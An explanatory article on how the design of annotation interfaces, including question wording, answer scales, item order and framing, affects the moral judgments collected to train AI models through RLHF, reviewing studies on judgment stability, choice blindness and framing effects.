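# How the design of elicitation interfaces changes the moral judgments used to train AI

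## What is an elicitation interface, and where does it enter AI training?

An elicitation interface is everything a person sees and can do when giving a judgment: the instructions, the question, the items to judge, the answer options, their order, any pre-set answer and any feedback. AI developers use these interfaces to collect judgments from annotators, the people who label, rate or compare items to produce training data. Many of these judgments are moral, such as which of two chatbot replies does more harm, or whether the chatbot should have refused. Developers then train models on the answers, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people are likely to prefer. Decades of survey research and psychology show that people's answers depend partly on how the question is asked, so a model trained on those answers may also pick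 up effects of the interface.

### One annotation screen

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published one of its early screens together with the instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a chat window in which a paid worker types a message and gets two replies, A and B. The worker has to pick the more helpful and honest one, using a row of buttons that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The chat then continues from the chosen reply. Simple as it looks, the screen embodies a good many decisions:

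- What to ask. On the helpfulness task workers picked the better reply. On the "red-teaming" task, where they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one.
- How much to define. Anthropic mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, but it told them that lying isn't helpful and that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour.
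- Which replies to show, and how many at once.
- Which answers to allow. The row of buttons had no tie. Workers who found the replies equally good or bad had to press a small button near the middle.
- What to record. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and turned the rest into plain A-or-B choices of equal weight.
- Whom to ask. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

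Some of these decisions interact. The instructions recommended the middle buttons especially when both replies had serious problems, but pressing the weakest button removed the comparison from the dataset, so the dataset kept no record of a worker's view that both replies were unacceptable. The red-teaming question caused a larger problem. Because workers kept choosing the worse reply, their conversations became increasingly harmful, and Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers to have people choose the better reply instead.

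### From one judgment to a trained model

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, used a prompt in which a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting into legal trouble. Reply A might object to the plan and warn of penalties, while reply B might calmly list what the law permits.

Annotators see the instruction first, and it can determine their choice before they read either reply. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators labelling training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator could reasonably choose Reply B under the training instruction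 and reject it under the evaluation instruction without changing any moral view.

The next part of the interface is the items, which are the replies an annotator compares. Annotators can express a preference only between the replies on the screen, and replies from language models tend to resemble each other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* studied 15,000 participants in five countries and found far more variety in their preferences than in the replies of 21 models. Existing ways of collecting comparisons could not capture that variety because the candidate replies were too alike. If replies A and B both object to the manager's plan, for example, choosing between them doesn't show whether the annotator thinks the model should object.

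After annotators answer, the developer has to combine their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) mentions majority rule as one common method when several people judge the same item. In Anthropic's set-up, the person who wrote the message also chose the reply, so a comparison usually rested on one person's answer. Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rate written criteria for a good reply, then used language models, with human review, to merge overlapping criteria and keep up to four compatible ones with high ratings. For the hiring prompt, participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Neither criterion remained after the merging and selection, though the final four do include mentioning the business advantages of women leaders and warning about legal risk.

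The combined answers train a reward model, a model that gives any reply a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that an annotator picks reply A over reply B, r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices annotators made. The formula was still standard in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

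The reward model gives each reply one score for everybody, which is a strong assumption about people. If 73% of answers favour reply A over reply B, the gap between their scores is one point whether 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are wavering. Bai and colleagues checked how well the score gaps predicted workers' choices and found a very close fit on the helpfulness data, and a slightly worse one once they mixed in the harmlessness data. But a good fit shows only that the reward model predicts which replies workers choose, and these workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

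In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more probable the model in training makes it than a fixed reference model does, then fits these scores to the annotators' choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

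### The main types of interface

Pairwise choice, as on Anthropic's screen, is still the main method. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as extra information. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle, but Anthropic's eight-point scale had no midpoint. Companies also show users of their chat products two replies and ask which they prefer, though outsiders often can't tell whether these choices are used for training or only for evaluation.

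In ranking, annotators put several replies in order. The historical example is InstructGPT, whose annotators first rated each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it "expresses moral judgment". They then sorted four to nine replies from best to worst and were encouraged to mark ties. Nine replies yield 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked them whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

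Rating scales and sliders record how much a person favors or opposes something. In the *CoVal* study, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to each prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. OpenAI released the results in January 2026 as an experimental dataset. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are also a rating scale, with two points.

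Rule-by-rule judgment splits the question of whether a reply is harmful into separate questions. Coyne's example is DeepMind's 2022 work, in which annotators judged whether a reply broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a version of this idea. Annotators score each reply separately on matters such as factual grounding and safety before comparing replies side by side. The designers also included the model's own analysis of what the user wanted, so that annotators would base their judgments on accurate information.

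When people vote on written principles, they judge rules instead of individual replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and, after 30 votes, could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers sorted voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. Agreement of 95% in both groups gives a score of 0.90, but 95% in one and 50% in the other gives 0.48. The cutoff was 0.723, so a principle that divided the groups was unlikely to pass, even if one group strongly supported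 it.

These designs produce very different raw answers, but much of the difference is lost before training. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces, from side-by-side video clips to linked lists of factual claims, and all six ultimately produce pairwise preferences. Shi criticizes alignment research for treating the interface as an "implementation detail".

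### What developers publish

Little is publicly known about the interfaces used to collect human judgments for AI training. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how subtle changes to it affect users. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Commercial developers also disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the indicators and the set of companies had changed, but training data was among the most opaque topics. One indicator covers the instructions that companies give to people who produce data. None is specifically about the answer options, the order of items or the pre-set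 answers, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing its interface.

This secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about current models. The best-documented screens date from 2022, and most evidence on interface effects comes from academic experiments and public datasets.

### Where human judgment enters when AI gives the feedback

Much of the comparing no longer needs people, because in reinforcement learning from AI feedback a language model chooses between the replies. This is cheaper and easier to scale. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Human moral judgment still enters training, but in ways that are easier to overlook.

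Elicited judgments can enter training through written rules. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to replies. Company staff usually write the principles, though Huang and colleagues trained a model on principles that came out of their public vote. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked replies to value-laden prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Spec. The participants never reviewed the Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them about the final wording, so they influenced the rules only through their responses to prompts and replies that OpenAI had selected.

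Moral judgments can also enter training through old survey answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference dataset for training from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples. The questionnaire then acts as the elicitation interface, though its designers made it for other purposes. An AI rater can also carry over the effects of earlier preference data. OpenAI notes that its ranking model had previously been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

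### Random error and directional shift

Four terms from survey research and psychology recur in the evidence. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same facts in different words, such as "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die". An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order in which people see things. For example, a mildly rude reply may look worse after a polite one than after a string of threats. A default is an answer that is already selected, or that counts if the person does nothing, such as a "not harmful" box ticked in advance. To detect the effects of any of these, researchers run a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of the same question, so that any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the version.

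Whether an effect matters for training depends on its direction. Suppose 52% of annotators really favour reply A over reply B. If one answer in ten is a slip of the finger, equally likely among both groups of supporters, A's share falls to 51.6%. The preference looks weaker, but A stays ahead, and with enough annotators the developer will find that out. If the layout instead leads one in ten of A's supporters to press B, but none of B's supporters to press A, A's share falls to 46.8% and B wins. Adding annotators would then only make the wrong result look more certain.

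Real annotation data seem to contain directional errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise is unlikely to cause such shifts. But this doesn't show that the interface caused the lean, because people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views. Separating these explanations requires measuring how much people's moral answers change when the interface stays the same.

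## How stable are moral judgments when the interface stays the same?

Asking people the same question twice shows how much their answers vary when the interface stays the same. It also shows whether a 73% majority for reply A comes from firm preferences or from general wavering, which researchers can't tell from a reward model's scores. People with firm preferences would give the same answer both times. If everyone instead had a 73% chance of picking A each time, a person's two answers would differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

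This ordinary variation matters most when researchers show one person two versions of a question. If 15% of people answer the two versions differently, the change of version may have had no effect, because 15% might have changed their answers anyway. Split-ballot experiments, which compare separate groups, are less affected because random changes in opposite directions roughly cancel out. A five-point gap between two large groups can therefore be a real interface effect even if far more than 5% of people would change their answer if asked the same question again.

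### Do people have an answer before the question?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF assumes people already hold moral preferences and report them when asked, with occasional errors that disappear when enough answers are averaged. They cite sixty years of behavioural research against this assumption.

Part of that research began in 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, as though many had answered at random. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and well-informed people also give them when asked about something they have never considered.

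The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. One sign of this is that people may choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. John Zaller similarly argued that people hold many conflicting considerations about politics and answer from the ones salient at the moment. Someone judging whether a chatbot should write a racist speech for a novel's villain might think of artistic freedom on Monday and misuse on Tuesday, and give conflicting answers. Unlike non-attitudes, both answers reflect something she cares about.

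Repeating a question can only partly show whether people have settled preferences or construct their answers when asked. An unstable answer is evidence against a settled preference, but a stable answer fits both accounts, because someone who constructs an answer from the same screen may construct the same one each time, or may remember her earlier answer.

### Moral dilemmas, asked again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one death would save five lives. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should act. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names different. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points, but 46%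 of people never reversed and another 33% did so on only one dilemma.

Changing an answer is not a defect if the person has thought of a better reason, but reasons seem to explain few of these changes. A reasoned change should usually last, yet people who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change again in a third. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

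*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested choices between two options, the format AI developers usually use. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They made about 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. Three of these pairs were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. In one of the harder pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20 and had waited seven. The two also differed in weight, dependents and expected working hours.

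In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants analyzed gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Only five gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas, because they measure how often people gave their usual answer, not how often two answers differed. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten counts as 80% stable, but two of her answers drawn at random would differ 36% of the time.

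Close calls explain a good part of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then scored both patients with those weights. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. This is a problem for training models because close calls also provide the most information about where a person draws the line.

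They also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of this disagreement arises because each model is fitted to so few answers. Even when they simulated a person who always follows one fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89% of the time. A fairer estimate of the disagreement caused by real people's inconsistency is therefore about nine points, rather than the full twenty points by which two models of the same person differ.

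The kidney interface changed slightly between repetitions. To stop participants from recognising the repeated pairs, Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features, so some of the measured instability could be an order effect. The sample was also small, and the participants had no stake in the outcome.

### Changed minds and noisy answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when they found the pair difficult or took many features into account.

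The researchers then asked whether people were changing their principles or just answering noisily. They fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, then sorted people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs stayed the same and whether their fitted models did.

- 147 people were stable on both measures. Over time they relied more and more on the feature they considered most important.
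- 49 gave stable answers while their models changed. They also moved towards simpler rules.
- 55 gave unstable answers while their models stayed much the same. They kept weighing many features in each session.
- 153 were unstable on both measures. They used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted.

Even with this breakdown, a developer can't tell which changes to respect. People may simplify their rule because they are tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or because they have worked out what matters to them, which would favor their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't resolve this from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

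Instability also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model (GPT-2) fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions answered since training. Purely random choices would produce a constant error rate, so the way at least some of these people decided seems to have drifted within two weeks.

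### Inconsistent ratings in AI datasets

AI researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, in which just 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported doing so. Two recent checks gave mixed results, though neither task was mainly moral. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of replies for qualities such as form and meaning, and none of their repeat ratings moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.

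Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for repeats and near-repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers matched similar prompts that the same annotator had judged. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

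Both figures probably overstate the problem. The PRISM search matched prompts, and the replies were also identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other, so a large gap could be correct.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same annotator gave different scores to an identical prompt and reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

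| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
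| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The "Hello" case provides little evidence about moral judgments. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and only four involved moral or political values. Of those four, the researchers classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They also sorted cases partly by content. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about such an exchange, so the finding that all the small talk produced non-attitudes follows almost from the definition. Because they examined only inconsistent answers, the 57% figure is the share of inconsistencies that were non-attitudes, not the share of all annotations.

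No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, 17% of the answers differed by more than 30 points.

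Individual swings of this kind can change the average score a lot or hardly at all. On the reactor pair, 24% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, and the average harm score was 15 points lower for the second prompt. On a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% moved that far, but the averages differed by only one point. The reactor pair may show a real effect of wording, though "maximise power output" can also be read as a less destructive aim than "rapidly increase reactivity". Annotators didn't rate the identical prompt twice, so the data can't show how many of these swings would have happened without the rewording. A follow-up survey of only 15 participants didn't repeat identical prompts either. It tested two reworded pairs of harm prompts and found a statistically significant shift in one.

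The finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip once inconsistent annotators are removed rests on another measure again. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within a theme / variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all the annotator's scores

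A ratio well below 1 means the annotator scored prompts on the same theme alike. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, rated content 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated votes with five annotators per prompt. Drawing voters only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

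But a high ratio does not necessarily mean unstable judgment. An annotator who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a request to stalk someone 90 has widely spread scores within one theme, yet might give the same two scores every time. Removing high-ratio annotators could therefore remove some people who draw finer distinctions. The flipped verdicts show that the majority depends heavily on whose ratings count, but they are much weaker evidence that people without real opinions had distorted it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models.

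### Choice blindness

Other studies test for choice blindness, which is when people don't notice that someone has altered their answer. In the first experiment, researchers asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other face and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

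In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick paper survey to reverse two of each participant's stated moral opinions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's public preference data. After four of the 20 comparisons, the next page labelled the rejected reply as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

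The results don't establish that these workers had no preference in the first place. In 69 of the 200 cases, the written justification matched the reply the worker had originally picked, which suggests that the worker retained some memory of the choice. Another 42 justifications matched the swapped reply, 71 were too vague to classify, and in the remaining 18 cases the worker reported the swap. AI raters did most of this sorting, with manual checks. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap afterwards. People may stay silent because they trust the page, or because they don't care enough to complain. The page also showed only one reply, without its A or B label, which made the swap harder to spot. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether the original choices were stable.

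*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of faces, did ask people to choose again. Participants picked the same face the second time in 93% of pairs that the researchers had left alone, but in only 57% of pairs where the researchers had swapped the faces to misreport the first choice. Preferences were therefore stable over a short experiment, but a false report of the choice changed many of them. A high repeat rate under one interface doesn't guarantee that people will make the same judgment under a different one.

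The direct danger to AI training is limited to interfaces that show annotators their earlier answers, such as a review page. Wu's swaps came after the choice, so they didn't alter it (a separate experiment trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels). The indirect problem is wider. Keswani and colleagues want developers to collect reasons to tell a considered change from noise, but people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

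### How much is inattention?

A sceptic can fairly argue that most of these judgments were stable and that careless workers account for much of the instability. The first claim holds for easy cases, such as the kidney pairs with 99% stability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply, probably rest on stable preferences.

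Carelessness is common, but it probably doesn't explain all the changed answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 68 of the 356 people who returned for their second round for failing an attention check. In the PRISM data, an annotator who gave a score of 91 to a reply that only echoed the user probably hadn't read it. But the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas comes from people who passed the checks in both rounds. In the kidney study, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the hard pairs. If rushing had caused these changes, those answers should have been faster.

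People can pass an attention check without taking a hypothetical death seriously, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people might judge more consistently in real life. Paid annotators, much like the participants in these studies, judge invented or unfamiliar cases with little at stake. None of the studies deliberately varied how attentive people were, so it remains unknown how much of the instability comes from inattention.

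## How much do the wording of the question and the instructions change moral answers?

The best-known evidence that wording changes choices about life and death comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), they asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read the same outcomes described as deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The first program was chosen by 72% of those who read about lives saved, but only 22% of those who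 read about deaths.

A 50-point gap between two groups is far too large to come from people's ordinary inconsistency. The pattern suggests that people choose the safe option when they think about gains and gamble when they think about losses. But the two texts may not mean quite the same thing to readers, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could reasonably hope that some of them will live.

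Wording also matters in dilemmas with no gamble. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. For *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996), Petrinovich and O'Neill described dilemmas like this to half their participants in terms of saving people and to the other half in terms of killing them. More people agreed to divert the trolley when the wording was about saving the five. The effect was strong in this study, but Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded from their work as a whole that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

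Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested the save-or-kill wording on moral philosophers as well as laypeople. In their story, Carl can make loud noises to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should do so, in a sentence that ended either with the swimmers being saved or with the fisherman being killed. The ending significantly changed laypeople's ratings but not the philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem, the wording affected both groups. The philosophers' result in the shark case may be due to chance, since Horvath and Wiegmann ran five such tests without correcting for their number, and across all five the two groups didn't differ significantly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also found no sign that academic expertise reduces framing effects. Hiring annotators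 with training in ethics is therefore unlikely to stop wording from affecting moral judgments.

### The average framing effect

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral problem with a negative one. In experiments that compared separate groups, the groups' average answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this effect is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% answering yes.

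That average is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results were at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues statistically filled in the missing studies, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 46% against 54% on the same evenly split question. The 1981 result corresponds to a d of more than 1.2 by the usual conversions, which is much larger than a typical framing effect.

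It is also unclear how far the average applies beyond one story. Of the 243 measured effects, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variations on it, such as a different catastrophe or a different number of lives. Only 36 came from other problems. Still, the meta-analysis gives some reasons to expect framing effects in annotation work. The effects were as large online as in person, and students weren't significantly more susceptible than other people. The average effect was d = 0.43 for problems with no lives at stake and 0.51 for life-and-death problems, a difference that wasn't significant.

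### Is that enough to make moral judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, thinks framing effects undermine trust in moral intuitions. If someone would give contrary verdicts on two morally equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be wrong. When this happens often enough, nobody should rely on an intuition without independent support.

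Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts much of this but objects that the conclusion depends on how often framing changes the verdict. She estimates this from the difference between groups given different descriptions. If 90% of people call an act right under one description and 20% do under another, she infers a 70% chance that a given person's verdict depends on the description. The average in the studies she collected was about 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a clearly unjustified belief had a 45% chance of error, and Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for initial trust.

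Her figure has two weaknesses. Most of the effects in her table are order effects, and she left out the 1981 and 1996 studies because they asked people what they would choose or do rather than what is morally right. That exclusion makes sense for philosophers, but AI developers often ask annotators which reply they prefer, so the studies she excluded may be closer to annotation than the ones she kept.

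Subtracting one total from the other also hides some of the changes, as McDonald and colleagues point out. Suppose a new wording moves 30 people in 100 from yes to no and another 10 from no to yes. The totals differ by only 20 points, though 40 people would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore closer to an upper limit on stability than to an estimate of it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to give the same people both versions. But when they repeated dilemmas after a week, some people changed their verdicts even though the wording was the same, so a change between versions isn't always due to the wording.

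For AI developers, the net shift in answers matters more than the number of individuals who changed theirs, because a reward model learns from the totals. An eight-point shift is harmless if 90% of annotators agree, but it reverses the majority if it moves agreement from 46% to 54%. A developer who uses only one version of the question can't detect this.

### Facts, questions and standards

Wording can change an answer by changing the facts people notice, the question they think they are answering, or the standard they apply before saying yes. These effects are easy to confuse because they can produce the same data.

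Suppose 100 annotators have to say whether an online comment is threatening. If asked to score the threat from 0 to 10, 40 of them would give it a 3, 20 would give it a 5 and 40 would give it an 8. They say yes to anything that scores 5 or more, so 60 say yes and the comment comes down. Now suppose the developer changes the screen and only 40 say yes. There are several possible reasons:

- The new screen mentions that the comment quotes a song. The 20 people in the middle notice a fact they had missed, and their score drops to 3.
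- The new screen asks whether the comment "threatens violence". The 20 people in the middle had taken "threatening" to mean "hostile", and they now answer a narrower question.
- The new screen adds that a yes will delete the comment. Everyone sees the same threat as before, but they now want a score of at least 6 before they say yes.

The majority flips in each case and the labels are identical, but the developer should respond differently. If the song matters, annotators should know about it. If the word was ambiguous, the developer has to decide which meaning the policy should use. If the standard changed, someone has to decide how bad it is to delete a harmless comment compared with leaving up a threat. Asking for the 0-to-10 score as well would help identify a change of standard, because the scores would stay the same while the verdicts changed.

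In real experiments, it is often hard to separate a change in wording from a change in the morally relevant facts. In a trolley study that Demaree-Cotton cites, 65% of participants said that killing one person to save five was permissible when the person at the switch was "you", and 90% when it was "John". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's, so the change of pronoun may bring in morally relevant facts. Horvath and Wiegmann tested a similar change of perspective and concluded that it probably has no effect, so there may be little effect to explain.

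The evidence on moral vocabulary is about the question people understand. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave online participants 15 short stories and asked about the acts in them using one of four adjectives. People were readier to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone can do wrong with a good excuse and so deserve no blame. *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, a later study that compared seven such terms, calls the earlier evidence on whether they are interchangeable mixed. Until that is settled, a developer who collects answers about "inappropriate" replies shouldn't assume that they also show which replies people would forbid. (Developers sometimes reword a question on purpose, so that the answers better fit the algorithm that learns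 from them.)

### Asking about features or asking about a rule

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence from annotation. Many automated moderation systems rest on the idea that people can supply the facts and software can apply the rule. If annotators say that a comment contains obscene language, and the rule bans it, the software marks a violation. The study tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether the comment breaks the rule.

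They wrote four simple rules, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features:

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it... |
|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | shows a lot of skin, has text or images on it, or includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | is high in sugar, has a lot of fried food, or lacks a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking |
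| Forum comments | is negative about sensitive personal traits, threatening or obscene |

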